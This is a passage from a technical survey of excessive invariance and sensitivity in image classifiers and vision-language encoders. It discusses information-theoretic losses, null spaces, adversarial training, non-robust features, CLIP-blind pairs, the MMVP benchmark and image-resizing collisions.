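Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It therefore rewards logits that predict the label. Jacobsen and colleagues use mutual information to explain why this isn't enough. The mutual information $I(y; x)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label $y$ from learning $x$. An invertible network preserves all information about its input, so

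$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s).$$

The last term is the information $z_n$ adds about the label once the logits are known. Training with cross-entropy raises $I(y; z_s)$. If a single feature predicts the label perfectly on the training data, the logits can maximize $I(y; z_s)$ by encoding that feature alone. The last term is then zero, and the loss provides no reason for the logits to encode any other feature, however obvious it is to a person.

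In the worked example, suppose that half of the photographs contain a dog and none contains the faint pattern. Then $z_s$ gives one full bit about the label, which is all there is. But $z_n$ also gives one bit, because it includes $x_1$. A different way of splitting the same total reveals this duplication:

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s \mid z_n)$$

Here, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. If training could reduce $I(y; z_n)$ to zero, the unused variables would no longer contain information about the class, and the decision would have to depend on information that $z_n$ lacks.

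Jacobsen and colleagues created an extreme version of the problem in a dataset called shiftMNIST. In one variant, each training image has one extra pixel whose position reveals the digit. The test images lack this pixel, a change a person would barely notice. In another variant, the background texture reveals the digit during training but is random at test time. Networks trained with cross-entropy made no errors on the training images but misclassified up to 87% of the test images.

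### Making the unused variables uninformative

Their proposed remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from $z_n$:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

The weights $\phi$ of the added classifier, $q$, change so that it predicts the label as well as possible. The weights $\theta$ of the main network change so that the logits predict the label but $z_n$ doesn't. Jacobsen and colleagues also added a likelihood term to make training more stable.

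They prove that, under certain conditions, the logits keep all the available information about the label even when someone changes the distribution of images. Write $I_{\text{adv}}$ for mutual information after the change. The theorem assumes that training has reached $I(y; z_n) = 0$, that the change doesn't make $z_n$ more informative about the label, and that

$$I_{\text{adv}}(y; z_s \mid z_n) \le I_{\text{adv}}(y; z_s),$$

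which rules out cases where the logits become more informative once $z_n$ is known. The proof is short. The first two assumptions give $I_{\text{adv}}(y; z_n) = 0$, so

$$I_{\text{adv}}(y; x) = I_{\text{adv}}(y; z_s \mid z_n) \le I_{\text{adv}}(y; z_s) \le I_{\text{adv}}(y; x),$$

and all of these quantities must be equal.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Suppose training changes the example to $z_s = x_1 + 20\,x_3$ and $z_n = (x_2, x_3)$. If sofas are equally common with and without dogs, $z_n$ contains no information about dogs in ordinary photographs. Metameric sampling now works as it should, because combining the score of a dog picture with the unused variables of an empty picture gives $(1, 0, 0)$, a visible dog. But someone can still add a faint pattern of strength 0.05 to every picture without a dog, which gives every picture the score 1. The theorem doesn't cover this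 attack, because the label can now be read from $x_3$, which makes $z_n$ more informative. The loss can therefore remove one kind of excessive invariance while leaving the network as sensitive as before to a faint pattern. The theorem also concerns only information, so the network's fixed rule for turning logits into a class may still give the wrong answer after the change.

On ordinary MNIST, the new loss gave about the same test error as cross-entropy. A classifier trained on $z_n$ did better than the logits with cross-entropy, but poorly with the new loss. The poor result could simply mean that the added classifier was too weak to find the class information in $z_n$. As a separate check, metameric sampling with the new loss produced images that changed the style of a digit but no longer its identity.

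On shiftMNIST, the loss reduced errors by up to 38% for the pixel code and by about 28% for the textures, but the network was still far from reliable. These tests all used handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence that the loss would work as well on photographs.

### From the logits back to the representation

The exact result concerns only the logits, and two images with the same logits can have different representations. A probe on $R(x)$ might still easily tell the dog from the car. The invertible network is an extreme case because its full output retains every detail of the image, even when the logits are the same for a dog and a car.

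*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) describes a similar loss of information in self-supervised networks. People often train these networks with an extra module, called a projection head, after the layer they later use. If training makes the head invariant to colour changes, the head must lose colour information, but the layer before it can keep that information.

Logits also contain information that the decision doesn't need. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the highest final-layer logits of vision-language models can often be used to predict the number or colour of background objects better than chance, though the top two alone reveal little.

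In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) examined what the final classifier ignores in $R(x)$. They used a singular value decomposition to find the null space of the classifier's weights $W$, then removed the part of each representation that lies in it, which leaves every logit unchanged. To interpret the removed part, they trained a linear map from each network's representations to CLIP's image vectors. They then measured how far the removal moved the CLIP vector overall and how much it changed the vector's angle to a caption naming the correct class. Ideally, the removed part would hold details irrelevant to the class, such as background and pose, so removing it would move the vector but hardly change its angle to the caption.

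DinoViT, a vision transformer first trained without labels, came closer to this ideal than the other four ImageNet classifiers tested. With DinoViT, the angle to the correct caption typically changed by less than 1 degree. In one example from Yadid and colleagues, changes below about 3 degrees are barely perceptible. ResNet-50 did much worse on some classes, including porcupines and sports cars.

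They also moved representations of sports cars through the null space towards the caption "an image of a jellyfish". Each step changed the overall direction in CLIP's space by 40 degrees. The angle to the jellyfish caption changed by 12.0 degrees for ResNet-50 and 5.0 degrees for DinoViT, while the logits stayed the same.

DinoViT's advantage may come from its smaller null space, which has much less room for class information. Its representation has 1,024 dimensions, so a classifier with 1,000 independent rows leaves a null space of only 24 dimensions, compared with 1,048 for ResNet-50. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning without labels produces better invariances.

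Another limitation is that Yadid and colleagues change representations without finding images that produce them. ResNet-50's penultimate activations are never negative, but subtracting the null-space part can make some of them negative, which no image could produce. An image generator made the paper's pictures from the translated vectors, so they are illustrations and not inputs with equal logits. Metameric sampling produces a real input but provides little information about a standard network's penultimate layer. The null-space results are still good evidence that ResNet-50's representation contains class-related information that its final classifier ignores.

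*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its network has an approximate inverse, so one can move through the final layer's null space, which keeps a logit fixed, and map each point back to an input. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach et al., 2020) instead attaches invertible networks to an existing model to visualise its invariances without retraining it.

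*Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) extends the idea of a null space to whole networks. On MNIST and other image datasets, Li and Short used components that don't affect the prediction to disguise one image as another, and the network still classified the result as the hidden image.

Null spaces can also affect how classifiers handle ordinary pictures. Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't forget the nullspace!*, found that classifiers can fail on a new kind of picture because the picture's features fall in the null space of the features learned from the training data. This happened on five benchmarks, including ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Projecting intermediate representations onto the directions most useful for training accuracy consistently improved the results.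 *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that the part of the activations that contributes least to the output identified pictures very unlike the training data better than the full activations did. The final classifier can therefore ignore information that would show a picture is unfamiliar.

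## How adversarial training changes what a network follows and ignores

The independence cross-entropy loss targets excessive invariance, and it can leave a network as sensitive to faint patterns as before. Adversarial training targets excessive sensitivity by teaching a network to keep its answer when someone alters an image slightly. It also changes how the network responds to much larger alterations and which images share a representation.

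### Matching from any starting image

Engstrom and colleagues repeated their unlimited matching search on ResNet-50 networks trained against every change of Euclidean length up to 3. The altered picture came to resemble the target, whichever picture the search started from, whereas on standard networks it had still looked like its source. The target's main features were easy to recognise, though the copy was not exact.

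Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this only reflects what the training demanded by limiting how far the altered image could move from its source. If the network resists all changes up to length 3, the search has to go at least a little further, but it might then find a slightly longer change that is still invisible. The adversarially trained network's representation didn't come close to the target's until the limit was much larger than 3, unlike the standard network's. Even under a tight limit, where the match was poor, the altered image began to show features of the target.

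Failed searches don't rule out nearby matches, and some exceptions are known. Nanda and colleagues found matches that looked nothing like their targets, even on adversarially trained networks, and people still recognised late-layer metamers from these networks less often than photographs. So the distance claim is much closer to the truth for adversarially trained networks but doesn't hold for every image.

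The search also worked for pictures of things the network had never learned to classify. Most of these experiments used Restricted ImageNet, whose nine classes are all broad kinds of animal. Engstrom and colleagues started from random noise and searched for images whose representations matched those of photographs from other ImageNet classes and of structured random patterns. The resulting images consistently resembled the targets. A network trained only to tell nine kinds of animal apart therefore represents a good deal about pictures that contain none of them.

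Another experiment looked at the space between two representations. For photographs $a$ and $b$, Engstrom and colleagues searched for the image

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \big\| \lambda R(a) + (1-\lambda) R(b) - R(x) \big\|_2$$

for several values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Averaging the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, with both objects showing through each other. On the adversarially trained network, the images instead changed from one photograph to the other in a plausible way, without this ghosting. On the standard network, they looked much like the pixel averages, which is where the search had started. The evidence is a set of example pictures, though from randomly chosen pairs.

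Adversarially trained networks are worse at classifying ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.1% for the standard network to 57.9% for the adversarially trained one. The drop was smaller on Restricted ImageNet, from 98.0% to 92.4%. When an attacker could change each ImageNet image by a length of up to 3, the standard network was right 0.1% of the time and the adversarially trained network 35.2% of the time.

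### Cutting the weight on the faint pattern

In the worked example, the standard network computes $R(x) = x_1 + 20\,x_3$, where $x_1$ is a visible dog and $x_3$ a faint pattern, and ignores the sofa, $x_2$. Suppose that adversarial training cuts the weight on the pattern from 20 to 0.1:

$$R(x) = x_1 + 0.1\,x_3$$

The source is still the empty picture, $(0, 0, 0)$, and the target the dog on the sofa, $(1, 1, 0)$. The smallest change that matches them is now

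$$\delta = \frac{(1, 0, 0.1)}{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx (0.99,\; 0,\; 0.10).$$

This change is about 20 times as long as before, and nearly all of it goes into $x_1$, so the altered picture has to show a dog. A change of length 0.05, which used to close the whole gap, now closes only 5% of it. It does this by adding a very faint dog, much as Engstrom and colleagues saw features of the target under tight limits.

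But the change still doesn't touch $x_2$. The altered picture has the target's representation and no sofa.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* why sensitivity and invariance can change independently, as they do here. A linear map can stretch a small change by at most its largest singular value, which in this example is the length of the weight vector. Adversarial training cuts this value from about 20.02 to 1.005. The map ignores changes within its null space, which has two dimensions both before and after adversarial training.

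Adversarial training does rotate the null space, however. Before training, the null space contained $(1, 0, -0.05)$, so a dog could be removed without changing $R$ if an invisible pattern compensated for it. After training, it contains $(1, 0, -10)$ instead, so the compensating pattern must be 200 times as strong and would be hard to miss. The null space contains $(0, 1, 0)$, the direction for the sofa alone, both before and after training.

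### Why a network would follow a faint pattern at all

So far the example has treated the pattern as something that natural photographs don't contain. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs do contain such patterns and that they help to predict the class. They call any function $f$ from images to numbers a feature. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it stays correlated after the worst allowed change:

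$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards usefulness and makes no distinction between ears and an invisible texture.

They work this out exactly for a simple case, in which the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier then uses the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the features vary independently, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance. Some made-up numbers reproduce the worked example:

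| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sofa, $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Faint pattern, $x_3$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |

The pattern is as reliable a clue as the dog, because each has a mean one standard deviation from zero. Because the pattern is faint, it gets a large weight, and a change of 0.05 is enough to cancel it.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that for small enough limits $\varepsilon$, adversarial training in this model leaves the means alone but replaces $\Sigma$ with

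$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as $\varepsilon$ grows. In effect, the classifier treats every feature as noisier than it is, which hurts faint features most. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the weights in the table become about 0.84 for the dog and 0.43 for the pattern, so the pattern's weight relative to the dog's falls from 20 to 0.5. If the formula continued to hold for larger $1/\lambda$, the ratio would approach 0.05, so a weight of 0.1 stands for rather strong adversarial training. The sofa's weight remains 0 throughout, because its mean is 0. Making the other features seem noisier gives the classifier no reason to start using one that says nothing about the label.

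### Training a new network on matched images

If adversarially trained networks really do ignore faint patterns, it should be possible to use one as a filter and remove those patterns from a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, against changes of length up to 0.5.
2. For each training photograph $x$, pick another training photograph at random, and alter it for 1,000 steps until its representation is close to that of $x$.
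3. Give the altered image the label of $x$.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test photographs.

This repeats the matching search with $x$ as the target. The random source is unrelated to the label, so whatever it contributes to the altered image doesn't help predict the class. Only the properties that the adversarially trained network responds to should remain useful. A second dataset, made the same way but using a standard network for the matching, served as a control.

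| Training images | Training | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched on the adversarially trained network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched on the standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows the main result. The new network never saw an adversarial example in training, yet it withstood many attacks that defeated the ordinary one. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. It was still much less robust than an adversarially trained network, partly because the filter is imperfect. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture, so the altered images don't merely encode the first network's weights.

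The control dataset uses images matched on a standard network. Such images tend to look like their sources, so most of the labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on this dataset still classified 87.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The near-invisible changes that give a picture of a cat the representation of a truck must therefore contain information about trucks that also holds for real photographs of them.

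In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made the visible content of the training photographs misleading. They altered each photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to the class after its true one in the list, then labelled it as that class. A classifier that learned only from what the pictures visibly show would get every ordinary test photograph wrong. Networks trained on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

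These results are in some tension with the metamers, which other networks usually couldn't recognise, and with the matched pairs on CaffeNet, which were specific to one network. This may be partly because the tests measure different things. A new network given 50,000 examples of a pattern can learn it, even if a network trained on ordinary photographs gives that pattern little weight. The starting image also matters, since accuracy was only 45.6% when the matching on the standard network began from noise. And not every adversarial example works through a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the others "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues cite a way to construct such examples, from which no network could learn to classify. Standard representations probably contain both shared patterns that people can't see and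 quirks specific to one network.

### Less information, better reconstructions

Adversarially trained networks give better image reconstructions, including when a trained decoder produces them. Teterwak and colleagues found this for logits, and *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) found it for convolutional layers. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Maggipinto and colleagues, 2020) argues that adversarial training reduces the information a representation holds about its input, although better reconstructions seem to suggest the opposite.

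The answer depends on how one measures information. If a network gives every image a different vector of exact real numbers, the mutual information between image and vector is infinite, however tiny the differences are. To get a useful measure, Terzi and colleagues add random noise $n$ to the network's weights $w$. The noise is large for weights that hardly affect the training loss and small for those that matter. The "effective information" is the mutual information between the image and the representation that the noisy network computes:

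$$I_{\text{eff}}(x; R) = I(x; R_{w+n}(x))$$

A detail that exists only as a minute difference in $R(x)$ is lost in the noise and doesn't count.

They then connect this to Fisher information, which measures how strongly a noisy output responds to a small change in the input. If $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, $k$ the number of input dimensions and $H(x)$ the entropy of the images,

$$I_{\text{eff}}(x; R) \approx H(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{(2\pi e)^k}{|F|}\right].$$

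Adversarial training penalises the network's largest response to any small change in its input, which lowers the Fisher information and, with it, the effective information. On this account, the exact vector still contains the details of the picture, and a search can find them, but the classifier doesn't effectively use them.

The worked example suggests a further reason why reconstructions can improve. Terzi and colleagues show that a linear classifier's total Fisher information is proportional to the squared length of its weights. In the example, the squared length falls from $1^2 + 20^2 = 401$ to $1^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$, and the information falls in proportion if the constant stays fixed. The entire loss is in the faint pattern's part, since the dog's part stays at 1. The dog also becomes easier to recover. With the old weights, $R(x) = 1$ could mean either a dog or a pattern of strength 0.05,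 but with the new ones it almost certainly means a dog. A person judging reconstructions can see that the dog is clearer but not that information about the faint pattern has been lost.

This relationship holds only up to a point. In reconstructions from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the images were best at an intermediate training limit. With a smaller limit, the network was too irregular for the search to work well, and with a larger one, details began to disappear. Image quality also depends heavily on the search. When Terzi and colleagues added noise to the weights once, before starting, the search converged in about 200 steps instead of 8,000 and gave much clearer images.

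They also trained new classifiers on the representations to see whether details that the original task didn't need were still available. Which network did better depended on how different the new task was from the original. With networks first trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on handwritten digits was 88.1% for the adversarially trained network and 64.2% for the standard one. With networks first trained on ImageNet, accuracy on indoor scenes was 63.1% for the adversarially trained network and 72.8% for the standard one. Adversarial training seems to replace details that suit the original photographs with ones that are useful for less similar images, rather than simply adding accessible content to a representation.

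### Changing the digit without changing the answer

Adversarial training assumes that the changes it makes to an image don't alter what a person would say the image shows. If they do, the training rewards the network for ignoring content. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this had happened with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

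The researchers looked for small changes to an image of a digit that make people read it as a different digit. Their program took a digit, compared it with slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, and altered it towards the nearest one. In one version, no pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under such limits. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits.

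At least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 images the program altered, and for 88% of those altered by hand. All viewers gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

One of the networks tested was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct label for at least 87% of test images under any changes that altered no pixel by more than 0.4. The proof is sound, but "correct" means the label of the original image. On the 100 images from the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people only about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, no better than chance.

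Other defended networks had the same problem. At a limit of 0.3, the program found a smaller set of images that people read as a new digit. An undefended network's labels matched people's on 33% of these, while the labels of a network adversarially trained at that limit matched on none of them. The sets are small, but networks trained to withstand larger changes consistently matched people's labels less often. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

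A network can fit its training data despite this fault because MNIST contains few ambiguous digits. Every digit is centred and nearly black and white, so some crude properties predict the label and are very hard to change. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, although a person wouldn't define an 8 that way. Tramèr and colleagues found that also rotating and shifting the training digits made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended one did.

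### Why no single pixel distance avoids the trade-off

Choosing a smaller limit does not fully solve this, because the right limit differs from one direction of change to another. In the worked example, removing the dog and removing the sofa are both changes of length 1, but a dog classifier should respond to the dog's removal and ignore the sofa's. If it must withstand all changes of length 1, it has to ignore the dog as well, and if the limit is just below 1, it may still be confused by the sofa.

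Tramèr and colleagues give an argument that covers any measure of distance. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change to image $x$ that makes people label it differently, and suppose that some larger change leaves their label the same. A network that keeps its label only under changes up to some $\varepsilon < \varepsilon^*$ may wrongly change it for the larger, harmless change, while a network that keeps its label under changes larger than $\varepsilon^*$ will miss the smaller, meaningful one. Avoiding both errors requires a distance under which every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another.

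With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could label any new image by finding the nearest example, and it would always agree with people. Finding the right distance is therefore at least as hard as building a perfect classifier, and simple formulas over pixels don't achieve it. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

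This problem seems less serious for the results on ResNet-50, where the training limit of 3 is far below 19. A limit of 3 allows changing about 12 pixels by half the brightness range, or about 300 pixels, a square roughly 17 pixels wide, by a tenth of it. That could hide a distant bird but not the main subject of most photographs. The MNIST limit of 0.4 is much more permissive, since it lets a black pixel and a white one end up only 0.2 apart. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that their results concern a network's decisions under bounded changes and imply nothing about its feature layers, so they don't contradict Engstrom and colleagues.

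In one extreme case, though, the fault reaches every layer. A simple way to withstand small changes on MNIST is to round each pixel to black or white, at a threshold of 0.5, before the image enters the network. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe two images that people read as different digits but that become identical after this step, so no probe on the network could distinguish them.

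### Holding one class score and changing the rest

The digits show excessive invariance in decisions when the changes are small. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for it among large changes, and on photographs. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference image $x_0$ and looks for an image that is as different from it as possible at some stage of the network but has nearly the same score for one class:

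$$\text{maximise } \|A(x) - A(x_0)\|_2 \quad \text{while minimising } |z_c(x) - z_c(x_0)|$$

Here $A$ is the list of pixel values or the activations at a chosen layer, and $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, such as "cup". Stretch-and-Squeeze fixes only the class score and pushes everything else away from the original, to explore how much can change without affecting that score. A metamer search does nearly the reverse, because it keeps a whole layer's activations close to the original's.

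The search uses an evolutionary algorithm and no gradients. An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the algorithm tests 50 lists at a time. It gives priority to pictures that no other candidate beats on both goals, and builds the next 50 lists from the best 30%. The search runs for up to 500 rounds.

In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, pushing the pixels away mostly changed brightness and contrast. Pushing a middle layer away changed texture and colour, and pushing a late layer away tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. The late-layer result is roughly what one would hope for, since seeing an object from another side doesn't change what it is.

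Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to name such images, this time made from photographs in 12 categories. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, and a patch of noise followed shortly after. People recognised the images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one, averaged over the three stages. But the trends with depth were opposite:

- For the network trained against changes of limited Euclidean length (L2 training), recognition was best when the search pushed the pixels away, worse for the middle layer, and worst for the late layer.
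- For the standard network, recognition was best for the late layer. The pixels and the middle layer didn't differ significantly.

The advantage of L2 training therefore shrank towards the end of the network. Six other networks given the same images showed similar trends when they were also adversarially trained, and less consistent trends when they were not.

This doesn't conflict with the metamer results, because a class score constrains an image far less than a layer does. In ResNet-50, fixing one logit leaves 2,047 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions free, so the test examines what the decision follows and gives little evidence about whether $R(x)$ contains the content. The result suggests that even after L2 training, a class score can stay high when much of what makes the object recognisable is gone.

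This comparison may understate the benefit of L2 training, because the image generator learned from natural pictures and can't easily produce the faint, fine patterns that standard networks respond to. The images from the standard network may therefore look more natural than that network requires.

The decline with depth may also be specific to L2 training. Tausani and colleagues repeated the search on a ResNet-50 trained against changes that alter no colour value by more than 4/255, which is called L∞ training. When other L∞-trained networks judged the images, their accuracy stayed high or rose from the pixels to the late layer. But standard networks recognised fewer of the images, and no people were tested. L∞ training may make class scores follow recognisable content more closely, or these networks may simply share invariances that people don't have.

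## Different pictures that vision-language models encode alike

Unlike altered or synthetic images, pairs of unaltered pictures with nearly equal vectors can test whether distances between representations follow content among ordinary pictures. The best-known pairs come from the encoders inside vision-language models, which take both pictures and text and can answer questions about a photograph.

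### How a picture reaches the language model

Many vision-language models encode images with CLIP or a close relative. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that each output a vector. Training on a batch of captioned pictures raises the cosine similarity between each picture's vector and that of its own caption, and lowers it for every mismatched pair. The image vector therefore has to record whatever distinguishes one caption from another. Captions mention a dog much more often than the direction it faces.

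One common version of CLIP outputs 576 patch vectors and one summary vector, but compares only the summary vector with captions. LLaVA-1.5, one of the open models that Li, Koh and Du (2024) study in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, uses the patch vectors instead. A small network called an adapter converts them into the format that the language model uses for words, and the model then processes them along with the question.

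### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of pictures from the web, for pairs that CLIP encodes alike although they look different. There are far too many pairs to inspect by eye, so they used DINOv2 as a substitute for a viewer and kept pairs with

$$\cos_{\text{CLIP}} > 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos_{\text{DINOv2}} < 0.6.$$

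Two images are called a CLIP-blind pair if their embeddings, scaled to unit length, are less than 0.32 apart in CLIP and more than 0.89 apart in DINOv2.

Nobody optimised these pictures, so one can't dismiss them as artificial, but they are weaker counterexamples in other ways. Their encodings match less closely than those of the optimised pairs on ImageBind, which reached a cosine similarity of 0.98. The pictures also differ less. In one pair, the dogs face opposite ways, whereas the optimised pairs could match a dog with a car. Most people would say that the two dog pictures have similar content. So the pairs show that a small distance in CLIP doesn't guarantee agreement on details, but not that pictures with any content whatsoever can be that close.

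They also don't show how common the problem is. ImageNet's training photographs alone form about 820 billion pairs, and a search through that many can find very rare exceptions.

### The MMVP benchmark

Tong and colleagues looked for visible differences within the pairs and wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. These questions make up the Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP) benchmark. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing between two options scores 25%.

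They used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine kinds: orientation, the presence of a feature, an object's state, number, relative position, colour, physical structure, text, and viewpoint. Of the models they tested in late 2023, GPT-4V got 38.7% of pairs right, and every other model except Gemini scored below 25%. Four people answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly.

A model can do worse than guessing if it gives the same answer to both pictures in each pair. It is then always right about exactly one, so it gets half the questions right but no pairs. The original LLaVA scored about 6%.

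*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) gives more recent scores, by question and by pair. Together, the two percentages determine how many of the 150 pairs each model got fully right, half right or fully wrong:

| Model | Questions right | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.7% | 116 | 31 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3% | 71 | 69 | 10 |
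| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 52.3% | 31 | 95 | 24 |

GPT-5 got 116 of 150 pairs right (77.3%), twice GPT-4V's score, but it is still below people on single questions. In 31 of the 34 pairs it failed, it was right about only one picture, as happens when a model gives both pictures the same answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did worse than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B and got fewer pairs right than guessing would, perhaps for reasons largely unrelated to vision, such as how it formats its answers.

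Making the encoder larger didn't reliably help either. Tong and colleagues turned some of the questions into captions, with 15 pairs for each kind of difference, and tested whether ten CLIP-style encoders could match them to the pictures. OpenAI's original CLIP got about 20% of pairs right and the best encoder got 39.3%. An encoder with 5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the original, got 33.3%. More data and larger networks clearly helped only with colour and an object's state.

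### When two encoders disagree

The search finds pairs on which CLIP and DINOv2 disagree, but these aren't necessarily CLIP's mistakes, because DINOv2 might give two pictures very different vectors over a difference people consider trivial. For MMVP, people resolved this by choosing the differences and answering the questions. In *Unveiling Glitches*, Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024) relied more heavily on DINOv2. They listed each photograph's ten nearest neighbours under both encoders, treated divergent lists as failures of CLIP, and asked GPT-3.5 to find patterns in the captions. Some of those failures could equally be DINOv2's. Neither method can find differences that both encoders miss.

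A more neutral comparison asks which groups of pictures each encoder forms that the other doesn't. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, compute a table of similarities between all $n$ pictures for each encoder, $K_1$ and $K_2$, and take the difference:

$$\Lambda = \tfrac{1}{n}(K_1 - K_2)$$

They then compute the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, each of which assigns one number to every picture. Eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues pick out sets of pictures that only the first encoder clearly groups together, and those with large negative eigenvalues pick out sets that only the second does.

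Four pictures are enough to see why: a spaniel lying down, a spaniel standing, a terrier lying down and a terrier standing. Suppose that the first encoder gives a similarity of 1 to dogs of the same breed and 0 to others, while the second does the same for posture. Then

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvector $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac12$, separates spaniels from terriers, and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, with eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$, separates lying from standing.

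Something similar happened with real photographs. In dog pictures from ImageNet, Jalali and colleagues found that DINOv2 mainly grouped the dogs by breed and CLIP by gesture. A person describing the pictures could mention either, so I don't think only one encoder captures content. In another test, they printed words over pictures from ten ImageNet classes. CLIP grouped the pictures by the words, and DINOv2 grouped them by what was in the original pictures. This looks more like a fault in CLIP, at least for recognising objects.

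They also trained CLIP to group pictures more as DINOv2 does. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier on CLIP's frozen features from 67.2% to 73.9%, compared with 79.0% for DINOv2. But many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so this test favours an encoder that groups by breed, and a test of posture might have favoured the original CLIP.

### Lost before the encoder

When a vision-language model gets a visible detail wrong, preprocessing may have removed the detail before the picture reached the encoder, the encoder may have lost it, or the language model may have received it and not used it. We usually can't tell which from the answers alone.

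*Certified Interface Aliases*, from September 2026, constructs the resizing collisions mentioned earlier, in which the loss provably happens before the encoder. Suppose that the software halves the width with a bicubic filter, a common choice. Each new column of pixels is then a weighted sum of eight old ones, with weights

$$\tfrac{1}{256}\,(-3,\, -9,\, 29,\, 111,\, 111,\, 29,\, -9,\, -3).$$

Suppose we add $(1, -3, 3, -1)$ to four neighbouring columns that line up with the middle four weights. Leaving out the factor of 1/256, the new column changes by $29 - 333 + 333 - 29 = 0$. The window for the next new column starts two old columns later, so the same four columns line up with its first four weights, and the change is $-3 + 27 + 87 - 111 = 0$. Every other overlap cancels too. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes the mark visible but still leaves the resized picture exactly the same.

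A program called AliasForge uses such patterns to change the correct answer to a question. In one example, one picture contains three marks and the other contains two, so the correct count differs. After resizing, the two pictures are bit-for-bit identical.

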